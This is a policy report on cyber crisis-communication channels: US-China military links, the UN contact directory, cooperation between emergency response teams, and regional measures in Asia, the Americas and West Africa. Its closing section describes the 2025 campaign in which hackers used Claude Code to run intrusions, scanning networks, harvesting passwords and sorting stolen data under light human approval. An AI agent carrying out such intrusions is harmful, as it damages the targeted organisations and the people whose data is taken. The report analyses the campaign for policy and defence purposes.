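The two governments have been adding to these arrangements. The Chinese commander responsible for the area around Taiwan and the American commander in the Pacific held their first bilateral meeting in Canada, China.com reported in September 2026. At a summit in Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)), though neither appears to have announced a signing. In early November, a working group on crisis communication discussed "additional channels", according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications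 Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls the group annual, but this was only its fourth meeting since it began, apparently in 2020. A Chinese military spokesperson said that China "values strategic communication" with the American military (Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026)).

Freeman and McFarland caution that China has often negotiated new channels after a crisis to repair relations, then left them unused in the next one.

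### Which objections apply to a cyber or AI incident

If an AI agent run by an American company got into a Chinese hospital's network and started deleting files, the licence objection would be much weaker, because there would be no American patrol for Beijing to stop and Washington would presumably want the agent shut down too. Beijing could still argue that an incident line lets American companies release risky systems and apologise afterwards. The objection would apply fully if the agent worked for the American government, since China could then see the call as an attempt to excuse an operation after getting caught. Washington could make the same objection to Chinese calls about Volt Typhoon, because each government accuses the other of intruding on its networks, whereas the Americans do most of the patrolling near China's coast.

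The lack of authority would matter more. In 2001 Beijing struggled to reconcile five reports about a large aircraft, even though it was on a Chinese runway. Evidence about the agent would be scattered among the hospital, its internet provider and a company abroad, and Chinese officials might need permission even to confirm that the hospital was in trouble. The preference for secrecy that Wu describes would add to the delay, because a useful answer could reveal weaknesses in Chinese networks. An agent can do a lot of damage in the 24 hours that the Defense Telephone Link allows for a reply. Technical staff might answer sooner if the caller asked only for a server's address and not for a government's position.

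Beijing is probably more likely to use silence as a signal when a dispute is public. Refusing Austin's call showed resolve in a dispute that both countries were following, but ignoring a private warning about a hospital would have no such audience. Beijing could still cut off an AI line for unrelated reasons, as it did with other dialogues after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. But if an agent were still active in Chinese networks, the caller might know how to stop it, which would give Beijing the kind of motive to answer that it had in 2020.

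## The UN contact directory and the links between emergency response teams

Washington and Beijing have a direct line and know which offices to call, though calls sometimes go unanswered. Most pairs of states have no such line. If malware in a Tongan ministry were sending files to a server in Kazakhstan, officials in Nuku'alofa might not know which office in Astana handled such incidents, or what language its staff worked in. Two networks could help them. Since 2024 the United Nations has kept a directory of officials whom governments have named to receive messages about cyber incidents. National emergency response teams (CERTs) have their own network of contacts, which engineers began building more than thirty years ago.

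### How the directory grew

In 2013, a group of government experts at the UN recommended exchanging contacts, and in 2015 it proposed a directory, according to *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026), a history from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In 2022, a working group open to all UN members agreed to create one. Some states had worried about cost, sovereignty, and overlap with regional lists such as the OSCE's, and both the United States and China had early reservations. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs asked states for names in January 2024 and opened the directory on May 9.

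| Date | States taking part |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 92 |
| December 2024 | 112 |
| February 2025 | 116 |
| Late 2025 | More than 120 |
| July 2026 | 125 |

The figures for December and February come from an official's briefing in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025), the next figure comes from UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*, and the latest comes from Russia's delegation. The directory's growth has slowed considerably, from 24 new states in its first nine months to only nine in the next seventeen. About a third of the UN's 193 members are still outside it.

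### What happens to a request

Under the directory's founding rules, which the United Nations published in 2023, each state should name both a diplomatic and a technical contact if it can. A contact may be an office or a person. Each entry gives a telephone number, an email address and working languages, plus a name and title if the contact is a person. Participating governments get a login through their missions in New York. The public can see only a page describing the directory's purpose.

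The directory holds contact details and carries no messages. Two governments that want to talk have to agree on a channel themselves, whereas OSCE states can use a network that their organisation already runs. Diplomats are supposed to write to diplomats and engineers to engineers. The rules suggest four steps for the side that asks:

1. Call or email the contact, giving a name and affiliation.
2. Describe the incident in as much detail as possible.
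3. Ask for information and say how urgent the matter is.
4. Propose a channel for further messages, and name the agency that will handle the case.

The recipient should answer immediately if it can. Otherwise it should promise to look into the incident and, where appropriate, estimate when it will reply. A diplomatic contact can also take the matter to more senior officials. All of this is optional, and each state decides how to respond and what to disclose.

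Some officials probably avoid responding because they fear that a reply would concede something, and two provisions address this. Acknowledging a message does not mean agreeing with it, and telling a state that somebody is using its territory for an attack does not imply that the state is responsible. Both sides should also keep the exchange confidential unless they agree to share it. A foreign ministry could therefore reply that it had received a message and was checking, without conceding anything. These provisions probably would not have helped after the Hainan collision in 2001, because Chinese officials then seem to have lacked instructions more than legal protection.

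States have also wanted a standard template for messages but still haven't agreed on one. Under the 2023 rules, a template could ask for technical data and the nature of the request, but should still work when the sender lacks some of this information. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5*, a record of the working group's discussions in December 2024, lists suggestions for contact information, roles and responsibilities, and preferred channels. The Office for Disarmament Affairs circulated an example template in March 2025, but Dominioni describes agreement on one as an open question for the directory's new parent body.

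That body discussed it in July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript. Thailand wanted the emergency form to show urgency and confidentiality. Russia thought the draft could serve diplomats but said that engineers needed precise technical data. Côte d'Ivoire warned against any procedure that would slow an exchange down. The last two points conflict, because a government that waits for precise data, such as the exact times of connections and the fingerprint of a malicious file, may lose the hours in which a call would have been most useful.

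### Who answered the tests

The rules provide for a communication check, or ping test, every six months. The Office for Disarmament Affairs emails every contact without warning and asks for confirmation within 48 hours. It ran the first test on June 10, 2024, and the second on December 10, and an official from the office reported the second test's results to the working group, according to Digital Watch's record.

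At the time, 112 states had registered 281 contacts. A little under two-thirds of them (179) answered a simple email within the two-day deadline, 22 replied late and 67 did not reply. The figures do not account for the other 13. All the contacts of 46 states responded, some of the contacts of another 46 did, and none from the remaining 20 did.

The official apologised for holding the test so close to Christmas and asked contacts to save the sender's address, in case the next message went to their junk mail. Contacts might miss a test because of a holiday or a junk mail filter, without meaning to ignore the message, but a real call could go unanswered for the same reasons.

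These results are still more useful than anything the OSCE has published about its own checks, because they give a rate, but they do not show which states failed. The office sent formal notes to the missions of states whose contacts had not replied, stressing that it meant no censure. In July 2026 Russia proposed telling states the results so that they could deal with "dead contacts". That seems sensible, because a government that knows a contact does not respond can look for another route before it needs one.

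The first simulation exercise followed in March 2025. The office ran it online with UNIDIR and the International Telecommunication Union, another UN agency. They held three-hour sessions on four days so that officials in every time zone could attend one. Each state could send two contacts, who played either a diplomat or an engineer and exchanged information about a fictional incident. States that had not yet joined the directory could also take part. The exercise was entirely in English because the organisers lacked the money and staff for other languages.

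The exercise was meant to teach participants the two roles, not to measure how fast they replied. They had registered in advance and had facilitators on hand, so even a flawless performance would not show how a contact would handle a foreign accusation that arrived unexpectedly at night. The exercise was probably worthwhile as practice, particularly for officials from small states who had never sent such a message.

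### Requests that governments ignore

The working group finished in July 2025, and its final report made the directory a "voluntary standing tool" of a permanent UN forum, the Global Mechanism on ICT security. The General Assembly set up the forum in resolution 80/16, and El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, chairs it for 2026 and 2027, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*. States now review and develop the directory in the forum, while the disarmament office still runs it. The forum held its first substantive session in July 2026, and two thematic groups are due to start the practical work in December.

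At that session Russia's delegate said that certain governments in the directory "simply ignore our requests for political reasons", and that these were the countries that made unsubstantiated accusations about computer attacks. Russia also complained that some states had listed organisations with no authority to cooperate, or technical contacts who were not available around the clock.

Taken at face value, this means Russia has sent requests through the directory and some of its rivals have not answered. The delegate named no country and described no incident. The requests may have been genuine questions about attacks on Russian networks, but they may also have been meant to build a record of Western silence that Moscow could cite the next time somebody accused it of hacking. Outsiders can't tell, because the rules keep the exchanges confidential.

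Australia, speaking earlier the same day, said that requests should be proportionate and purposeful, and nobody should use the directory to overwhelm national contacts or create unreasonable expectations of a reply. It did not say who was doing so. Vanuatu raised the related concern that it has to handle the UN directory, regional arrangements, links between CERTs and a round-the-clock network under the new UN cybercrime convention, "often through the same handful of officials".

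EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, describes the directory as useful where states have no other contact and opposes using it to replace existing contacts. Russia calls the directory the working group's main practical achievement and wants a separate agenda item or a special group to develop it. Russia also presents contact between specialists as an alternative to public attribution, which many Western governments would not accept. A state can use the directory and still make public accusations, but a government that has just been accused has less reason to help.

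EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* observes that the new forum has inherited the old divisions between states along with the agreed measures. Those divisions were always likely to affect the directory. Before the directory opened, PIR Center's *Can a Global Contact Network Help Mitigate Cyber Conflict?* (2023) asked what would happen if a recipient disputed the facts, or ignored a request on the ground that everything was voluntary. The rules cover neither case. The directory is most clearly useful to governments that have no dispute but lack each other's contact details, such as Tonga and Kazakhstan.

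### Asking another team to take down a server

During the UN talks, Ghana, Colombia and Mexico explored a separate measure on technical cooperation between CERTs. States did not include it in the eight voluntary measures they adopted, and the directory's rules only take account of CERTs' existing networks. Those networks handle far more traffic, most of it routine, than the diplomats do.

Suppose a hospital in Osaka finds that its patient records are being sent to a rented server in São Paulo. Japan's emergency response team would first collect the server's internet address, the times of the connections and a sample of the malware. Public registers show which company controls the address. The team could write to that company, but a stranger's email may go unread for days, so it would probably also write to Brazil's national team, CERT.br.

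The Brazilian team would check that the evidence made sense, because a false report could cut off an innocent customer. It would then pass the report to someone it knew at the hosting company. National teams usually can't order a company to do anything, but most companies forbid such uses in their terms of service and will suspend the account. The Brazilian team would tell the Japanese team when the server was offline. If the police wanted a copy of the server's disk, they would have to ask through legal channels, which can take months. Switching the server off too quickly might also destroy the evidence.

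The procedure does not require anyone to establish who rented the server, so it would also work against an AI agent running there, at least until its operator, or the agent itself, started it up elsewhere.

The Japanese team would want the hospital's name shared less widely than the server's address. CERTs set such limits with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share information. British officials devised it in the early 2000s, and the current version dates from 2022.

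| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need it |
| AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need it |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

In the Osaka case, the sender might mark the hospital's name RED and the server's address GREEN. AMBER would be awkward for the address, because the hosting company is probably not a client of the Brazilian team, which would therefore need the sender's permission to pass the report on. The labels have no legal force, but other teams would stop sending information to a team that ignored one, and that would hurt a team that depends on tips from abroad. A label also can't override a law that requires the recipient to hand the information to its government.

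The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains the protocol. Response teams founded it in 1990, after self-spreading programs disrupted research networks and responders struggled to coordinate. It now has hundreds of members in more than a hundred countries, including the security teams of companies and universities as well as national CERTs. FIRST told a UN meeting in July 2026 that 31 of its members were in Mexico alone, according to a United Nations transcript. It mainly helps teams get to know one another, since existing members have to vouch for new ones, and everyone gets a list of contacts and a chance to meet at conferences. It does not take servers down itself.

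APCERT does something similar for national and other leading teams in Asia and the Pacific. The teams founded it in 2003 and hold a drill each year in which they respond to a simulated attack and send one another requests. China and Taiwan both have teams in APCERT, which calls the places its members come from "economies" to avoid the question of which are states.

### Estonia, 2007

On April 27, 2007, floods of traffic began to hit the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers. The authorities had just moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, which infuriated the Russian government and many Russian-speaking Estonians. Estonia's computer emergency response team (CERT) was about a year old and had only a few staff. It could help block foreign traffic at the country's edge, but most of the machines sending it were ordinary computers abroad that hackers had taken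 over, and only the networks that connected them could cut them off.

The Estonians sent addresses to colleagues elsewhere. Teams in Finland, Germany, Israel and Slovenia helped them reach the right networks and restore normal service. The traffic was heaviest around May 9, when Russia celebrates its victory in the Second World War, and subsided after May 18.

Political dealings between Estonia and Russia went much worse. Estonia's foreign minister accused the Kremlin on May 1, while the attacks were still going on. Estonian prosecutors then asked Russia to help identify suspects under a legal assistance treaty, but Russia refused, arguing that the treaty did not cover the request. In September, Estonia's defence minister acknowledged that he could not say for certain that the Kremlin had directed the attacks. An Estonian court convicted only one person, a student living in Tallinn.

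CERTs could help because they can block an address without knowing who is behind it. But the teams known to have helped came from friendly countries. Tonga's more recent experience is similar. Its delegate told the UN in July 2026 that when attackers hit the country's health system in 2025, Tonga got help quickly through existing relationships, then publicly attributed the attack jointly with Australia and New Zealand. Neither case shows that engineers can work together when their governments are at odds.

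### Do engineers keep talking when diplomats stop?

There are good reasons to expect they would. A hijacked server is usually a nuisance to the country that hosts it as well as to the victim. The request is small, and a team can grant it without admitting anything about who was responsible. Teams that ignore requests can expect others to ignore theirs. The exchange takes place out of public view, so refusing would send no signal, unlike China's refusal of Lloyd Austin's call in 2023.

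East Asia offers some evidence that emergency response teams can cooperate despite political disputes. The national teams of China, Japan and South Korea signed a cooperation agreement in 2011 and began regular meetings while disputes over islands and wartime history were keeping their countries' leaders from holding a three-way summit. The American and Russian teams resumed their exchanges in 2021, but only after their presidents had agreed to talk about ransomware.

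Sanctions have shown how much the global network depends on governments. FIRST, an American corporation, suspended the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei's team in September 2019, citing export restrictions Washington had imposed on Huawei that year. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it suspended teams from Russia and Belarus. A Finnish engineer could still email a Russian one, but the Russians lost access to the conferences, shared tools and mailing lists through which engineers come to trust each other.

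Nine months later, Russia presented its design for the UN directory. According to PIR Center, contacts would stay politically neutral, maintain their ties whatever the international situation, and be exempt from sanctions. This looks like a response to what had happened to Russian teams that spring. Yet the same presentation included a diagram in which a request went to a technical contact only if there was no tension between the states. Russia apparently wanted its engineers to stay connected to the network, and diplomats to take over as soon as a case became political. The UN's final rules include neither the sanctions exemption nor the condition about tension.

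China has also restricted what its engineers can share abroad. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules also forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. That December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. An engineer at the business had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in programs worldwide, and had told the tool's American-based maintainers before the company told the ministry.

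Security engineers normally warned the maintainers first. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council that China's civilian intelligence service, the MSS, had access to reports that companies made under the rules. A foreign CERT that warns a Chinese manufacturer of a flaw therefore has to assume that Chinese intelligence may read about it before customers have a fix, and may reasonably decide to say less.

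The difficulty is more direct where the emergency response team belongs to an intelligence service. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, and Australia and Canada have similar arrangements. Russia's national coordination centre for computer incidents, which presented the concept for the UN directory, belongs to the FSB. If the recipient's colleagues are running the operation, they learn from a request for help which of their servers to abandon and which the victim has missed.

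Defenders of the arrangement answer that spies know the most about intrusions and can give better warnings. Britain's centre publishes a lot of advice and works with teams worldwide. UN members also endorsed a norm in 2015 that states should not use their emergency teams for malicious activity or attack those of others. But the norm is voluntary, and a foreign engineer has no way to check that the people who receive the request are kept separate from the people who break into networks.

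This evidence suggests that technical contacts keep working fairly well during ordinary diplomatic disputes, but not during a war or under sanctions, and that they work worst when the victim suspects the state it is contacting. They are probably still the best place to start when no political actor is obviously behind an incident, such as one caused by a criminal's server or a company's runaway AI agent, provided that the victim can say so without first having to prove it.

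### What engineers may not say

Technical teams routinely confirm that a machine is sending hostile traffic and get it disconnected, but they may be unable to do even this if the machine belongs to a ministry. Privacy law often prevents a team from naming the customer, and secrecy rules may prevent it from explaining how it knew about the attack.

Whether a dispute escalates depends on questions that are further outside an emergency response team's authority. An engineer can't say that the government did not order the operation, that the operation will stop, or that the government accepts responsibility for the damage. An engineer on the victim's side can't promise that ministers will wait another day before retaliating. Even engineers who knew the answers might break the law by giving them.

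Under the UN rules, such matters go to the diplomatic contacts, who may raise them with senior officials. If an AI agent built by a defence contractor wiped a foreign hospital's files, the technical team might take the server offline within hours. The diplomat would still have to ask the defence ministry whose agent it was and get permission to share the answer.

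## Regional measures in Asia, the Americas and Africa

Governments in the Asia-Pacific region and the Americas began listing cyber contacts through regional organisations in 2018, six years before the UN directory opened. West African governments agreed on a list at the end of 2024. The organisations copied freely from one another, and the steps for making an inquiry are almost identical in the Asian, American and UN rules. Their memberships differ much more, which affects how much each group could agree on and whom its members can reach.

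| | ASEAN Regional Forum | Organization of American States (OAS) | Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | A work plan listing possible activities, 2015 | Eleven measures, 2018 to 2022 | Three measures, 2024 |
| Who runs the contact list | Malaysia and Australia | The secretariat of the OAS counter-terrorism committee | The ECOWAS Commission |
| Contacts | 20 of 27 participants by April 2024 | 84 people by 2025 | All 12 member states by late 2025 |
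| Tests | Occasional, no response rate public | Regular, "consistently high" response but no figures public | First one planned for late 2025 |
| Known use in an incident | None | Ransomware attacks of 2022, few details public | None |

### Rivals in one forum

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has eleven members. Its Regional Forum, founded in 1994, adds sixteen outside participants, including the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Japan and both Koreas. The forum's foreign ministers adopted the cyber work plan in Kuala Lumpur in August 2015 (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2015).

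The plan lists activities that governments can choose to pursue, and each needs one sponsor from ASEAN and one from outside. The sponsors write a concept paper and take it to a study group, which is open to every participant and has usually met twice a year. If everyone there agrees, the paper goes to the forum's meeting on cyber security, then to a group on confidence-building in general, then to senior officials, and finally to the foreign ministers. An objection at any stage can stop it. Pleil reports that participants have blocked many proposed workshops, mostly because of geopolitical and ideological disputes, and that the forum holds only one or two a year.

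Russia hosted the ASEAN Regional Forum's April 2024 cyber meeting in Moscow, two years into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States and China both joined by video, and North Korea was one of six participants that stayed away. Delegates discussed three proposals but settled none, according to the forum's *Co-Chairs' Summary Report of the 6th ARF ISM on ICTs Security* (2025). None of the proposals required a government to discuss its own hacking. Australia and three Southeast Asian governments wanted a workshop on a questionnaire about the UN's voluntary rules for state behaviour, but Russia objected that it stretched those rules. Russia wanted a workshop on investigating cybercrime, which a few participants thought other ASEAN bodies already covered. China wanted a seminar on online scams, and several participants asked for a clearer definition of a scam.

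The contact directory is the forum's most durable product. Malaysia and Australia proposed it after a joint workshop in 2014 and still maintain it. It has no website, so the sponsors circulate a digital list and check the entries at each study group meeting. States can name diplomats, engineers, police or security officials, and can add senior contacts to be called only if an incident matters for regional security. Before the Moscow meeting, the sponsors tested the working-level contacts and reported that the directory was in good order, but also that the test had "highlighted the importance of swift responses", which may mean that some contacts were slow to reply. The public record doesn't list the 20 participants that have named contacts, so North Korea may or may not be among them.

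A parallel list had better coverage earlier. By late 2018, 16 of the 18 countries whose defence ministers meet through ASEAN had named contacts, according to the ASEAN Regional Forum's *Co-Chairs' Summary Report of the 2nd ARF ISM on ICTs Security* (2019). The 18 include the United States, China and Russia but not North Korea.

In 2018 Singapore and the European Union also proposed a consultation procedure for attacks on critical infrastructure. A state that suspects another participant notifies it through the directory without assigning blame. The recipient should acknowledge the message promptly, ideally within 48 hours, and say when it will answer. The OSCE's consultation rule has no such deadline. The two governments can then talk, with a mediator if they like, and take an unresolved case to the UN Security Council, where China, Russia and the United States each have a veto. Pleil found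 no record of anyone using the procedure.

The WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017 would have been an obvious test case for the forum, but it came a year too early. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 156 countries, and the United States later blamed North Korea. China cited WannaCry in 2018 when it proposed that participants share information about emergency responses. The proposal led to one workshop, held in Malaysia in 2020 and attended by 45 people from 15 participants. No government is known to have used the forum to ask North Korea about the attack. A working contact there would be valuable to Japan, which has no diplomatic relations with North Korea. The United States, China and Russia gain less from the forum because they have other ways to reach each other, but their disputes hold up other participants' proposals.

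The Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia includes India and Pakistan, and Israel and Iran, two pairs of rivals with no known cyber hotline. It adopted five cyber measures in 2021, with China and Russia coordinating the work. The measures call for dialogue, trust and the sharing of good practice, and have so far produced only workshops.

### Southeast Asia's own response team

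Southeast Asian governments do most of their practical cyber work inside ASEAN, without the outside powers. Since 2020 their national CERTs have met twice a year to discuss threats and incidents and coordinate their responses. In October 2024 ASEAN opened a regional team, which Singapore hosts and pays for. It is supposed to pass on warnings, train staff and coordinate the national teams in a crisis.

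ASEAN's warnings and training are further along than its work on crisis response. In its cybersecurity strategy for 2026 to 2030, ASEAN (2026) counts 17 of the previous strategy's 19 initiatives as complete, including the regional team. But it acknowledges that members' different definitions, communication protocols and procedures can hinder a joint response. Two years after the team opened, ASEAN had not yet settled what a regional response would involve. It lists drills, a guide to good practice and a feasibility study on regional crisis response among its remedies, but only as "potential initiatives".

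### Eleven measures for the Americas

In 2009 the OAS became the first regional body to mention cyber security in a list of CBMs, according to EU Cyber Direct's *2009 first Cyber Confidence Building Measure*. The entry only urged members to exchange information and experience. In 2017 the organisation's counter-terrorism committee set up a working group to draft more specific measures based on UN expert reports. The OAS's *Resolution on Working Group on Cooperative and Confidence Building Measures for Cyberspace* gave the group a purpose much like that of the OSCE's measures, to reduce the risks of "misperception, escalation, and conflict".

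The group first met in Washington in early 2018 and agreed on two measures: governments would share their cyber policies and name a contact at the political level. It added four more in 2019, mainly to involve foreign ministries in a subject that many governments had left to engineers. The last five, from 2022, cover women's participation, international law, the UN's voluntary rules, work with companies and civil society, and scales for rating how severe incidents are.

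An official who calls another government under the second measure cites the measure by number. As under the UN rules, such a call isn't an accusation, but it does mean the caller thinks the incident may affect national security. The foreign ministry that receives the call therefore knows it is more than a routine technical query.

Training supports many of the other measures. The OAS secretariat runs courses in cyber diplomacy and has taught more than 850 officials from over 30 countries. Registered contacts get priority for places on these courses so they can get to know one another. Engineers have a separate network, CSIRTAmericas, which connects the region's response teams and receives funding from Canada and the United States.

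Pleil rates four of the eleven measures as widely implemented: the two from 2018, plus the foreign ministry contacts and the training. Six are partly in use. The severity scale was the only measure on which no work had been done by December 2025, although it would probably help most during an emergency. The United States had presented its own scoring system, and members were considering a common one that the engineers' network could help introduce.

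The OAS has fewer members that are openly hostile to each other than the Asian forum does. Cuba has been absent for decades, and Nicaragua left in 2023. This makes agreement easier, but members can't use the OAS list to reach some of the governments they are most likely to suspect.

### Costa Rica, 2022

On April 17, 2022, the ransomware gang Conti, which had declared its support for Russia, began attacking the Costa Rican government. It demanded $10 million, which Costa Rica refused to pay. *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that the attacks disrupted tax, payment and customs systems and that the gang published most of the 672 gigabytes of data it had stolen. AS/COA's *LatAm in Focus* reports that the attacks cost roughly $30 million a day and that hospitals and clinics cancelled thousands of appointments.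 President Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on May 8, his first day in office.

Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Israel and Spain sent Costa Rica technical help to restore services after the 2022 ransomware attack, according to CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*. *Costa Rica under Cyberattack by Russian Conti Gang*, in the US military magazine Diálogo Américas, reports that the three governments also supplied weekly lists of technical signs for detecting the gang's intrusions, but that the foreign support consisted mainly of training for public agencies. The US State Department offered up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders.

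The OAS's role is less clear. Pleil cites the Conti attacks as a notable example of the contact network in use, and quotes seven Latin American governments that called them "a turning point for regional cybersecurity collaboration". The governments said this because the attacks had shown how much timely information-sharing mattered. Their explanation doesn't establish who contacted whom during the attacks or whether a warning reached another country in time. Of the three governments known to have sent help, only the United States belongs to the OAS.

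The measures don't oblige anyone to send help. The attacks raised questions about whether Washington should protect friendly countries, according to the Associated Press' *Costa Rica, 'under assault' is a troubling test case on ransomware attacks* (2022). The eleven measures, including the five adopted that year, don't settle this. Costa Rica also couldn't use the OAS list to reach Moscow, since Russia is not a member, and American talks with Moscow on ransomware had collapsed shortly before Conti struck.

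A good crisis channel might not have changed much, because the gang had identified itself and nobody had accused another government. Costa Rica mostly needed working backups and people who could rebuild its systems, so the case is often a better argument for training than for hotlines.

### What Africa has adopted

The African Union does not appear to have adopted any cyber CBMs. Pleil's survey of organisations that have explicitly adopted them omits the African Union and describes ECOWAS as the first African region with such measures. The Union does have two other instruments that serve some of the same purposes.

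In early 2024 the African Union adopted a common position on how international law applies to cyberspace. It holds that a state acts unlawfully whenever it enters computers on another state's territory without permission, even if it does no damage. Many Western governments take a looser view. The African position would rule out pre-positioning and much ordinary spying, and foreign governments can now predict how African states would judge such an intrusion. The Organization of American States treats the exchange of legal views as a confidence-building measure because it provides this predictability, though it encourages each member to write its own position.

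The African Union adopted the Malabo Convention in 2014, and it came into force in 2023. It deals mainly with domestic measures, such as laws on cybercrime and data protection, but it also encourages governments to set up response teams and exchange information about threats. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it, so on paper it is stronger than a CBM. But neither the convention nor the common position specifies whom an official in Nairobi should call in Cairo when a bank's systems fail, or how soon the official should expect an answer.

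ECOWAS has started to fill that gap in West Africa. Its members agreed to share cyber policies and strategies, name diplomatic and technical contacts, and raise awareness of threats. Officials had considered many more ideas over two years of workshops. ECOWAS held one of these in Accra in June 2024 with the German foreign ministry, the European Union and other partners (ECOWAS, 2024). Officials also visited the OSCE to see how its system worked, but did not adopt a consultation rule like the OSCE's.

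The ECOWAS measures have legal force, which is unusual for CBMs. Ministers adopted them as a directive, which binds members to the goal but lets each decide how to reach it. All twelve members named contacts quickly. ECOWAS encourages them to name the same people as in the UN directory, which makes sense for ministries with only a few cyber specialists. At the end of 2025, the Commission had not yet set up a website for the directory, and there had been no activity under the other two measures.

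Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left ECOWAS in January 2025 after relations with the rest of the bloc broke down. ECOWAS has a complete list of contacts partly because these three governments, the ones most at odds with it, are no longer members. A member that suspected one of them of an attack would have to look for a contact elsewhere.

### Must capacity come before confidence?

Pleil calls capacity "a prerequisite for successful implementation" of CBMs. ORF America's *Southeast Asia Cyber Policy Dialogue Meeting Summary* reports that participants in a 2023 meeting drew a similar conclusion about cooperation in general. Nigeria, speaking for African governments, asked the UN's new cyber forum to focus on threats and on building capacity in developing countries, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

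In a crisis, a government that can't tell an intrusion from a faulty update doesn't know whether it has a reason to contact another government, and can't give a useful answer when one calls.

The United States, China and Russia have more technical capacity than almost any other state, yet they trust each other very little. Better training would not have made Beijing take US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's call about the Chinese balloon in 2023. ECOWAS named all its contacts before it had a website to list them on, so states can set up a basic channel without years of training first.

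Critics could fairly object that training gets attention because it is easier to fund. Donors can count the people trained, and courses rarely offend anyone. By 2025 a Japanese-backed centre in Thailand had trained 2,741 officials, and one in Singapore had trained 2,033 senior officials, while a regional crisis response was still a subject for a feasibility study. To agree on a crisis procedure, governments must decide in advance who may speak to foreigners and what they may reveal, and donors may see no results until a crisis occurs.

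The objection is weaker for the OAS, where the courses also bring the contacts together. But a lack of money can't explain why neither the OAS nor the ASEAN Regional Forum has published the response rate of a test, since doing so would cost almost nothing. Governments may not want others to know how often messages go unanswered.

Countries in Costa Rica's position probably have to build capacity first so they can recover from an attack. But the need to build capacity is a poor reason to delay adopting a reply deadline or running a surprise test, which depend more on political will.

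### AI on the regional agenda

All three regions have begun to discuss AI, mostly as a new source of familiar threats. The 2026 ASEAN strategy warns that attackers can use AI to write more convincing scams and that the region lacks AI security specialists. It also suggests that AI agents could help defenders cope with large numbers of attacks, and asks members to share more information about AI threats. A 2025 report by the OAS and the Inter-American Development Bank found that AI was amplifying existing risks in Latin America and the Caribbean, according to GCSCC, the Oxford research centre that worked on the report (*Third OAS–IDB Cybersecurity Report 2025 based on CMM published*). ECOWAS reports that a speaker at a West African briefing on cyber diplomacy called for AI to be met with "diplomatic skill, policy coherence, and regional unity".

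None of these organisations is known to have written a procedure for incidents that an AI system causes. Their existing contact rules would still apply, since a caller only has to describe what happened. The OAS list might work better for an AI accident than it did against Conti, because many of the most capable AI agents come from American companies and the United States is an OAS member. If a runaway American agent were attacking Costa Rican hospitals, a Costa Rican official could call a government able to contact the company. A West African official would have to look outside ECOWAS for such a government.

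## The AI-run espionage campaign disclosed in 2025

In September 2025 hackers used Claude Code, an AI agent for programmers made by the American company Anthropic, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic noticed the misuse in mid-September and made it public on November 13, blaming a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the campaign as the first documented cyberattack that ran largely without human intervention at scale. Nearly all the public evidence about the campaign comes from Anthropic.

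### What the people did and what the agent did

The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. A person named each target. The agent examined the target's network, looked for weaknesses and reported what it found. A person read the report and decided whether to attack. Once inside, the agent collected passwords, moved through the network and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People authorised the use of the passwords and made the final decision about what to take.

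In one of the report's examples, the agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, the agent worked through a database for two to six hours, and the operator took five to twenty minutes to approve what to extract. In a shorter post published the same day, Anthropic said the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign.

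The percentage is less exact than it looks, because Anthropic applies it in one place to tactical operations and in another to the whole campaign, and does not explain how it measured either. It is also unclear whether the percentage takes into account the hackers' work in building the system that directed the agents. Anthropic's post originally said that the agent had made thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

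The agent also made mistakes. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Even so, Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, estimated that the hackers had used Claude to do the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. His written testimony is in *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a December 2025 hearing.

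The few minutes of human work matter more to diplomats than the hours of AI work because people picked the targets and approved the break-ins. A government that employed those people could not blame a malfunction, though it might do so after an incident that no state intended.

### Whom Anthropic told, and when

| Date (2025) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Early to mid-September | The hackers begin their first confirmed attacks |
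| Mid-September | An automated system at Anthropic flags the activity and staff investigate |
| The next ten days | Anthropic bans accounts, notifies affected organisations and works with the authorities |
| November 13 | Anthropic publishes its report |
| November 14 | China's Foreign Ministry rejects the accusation |
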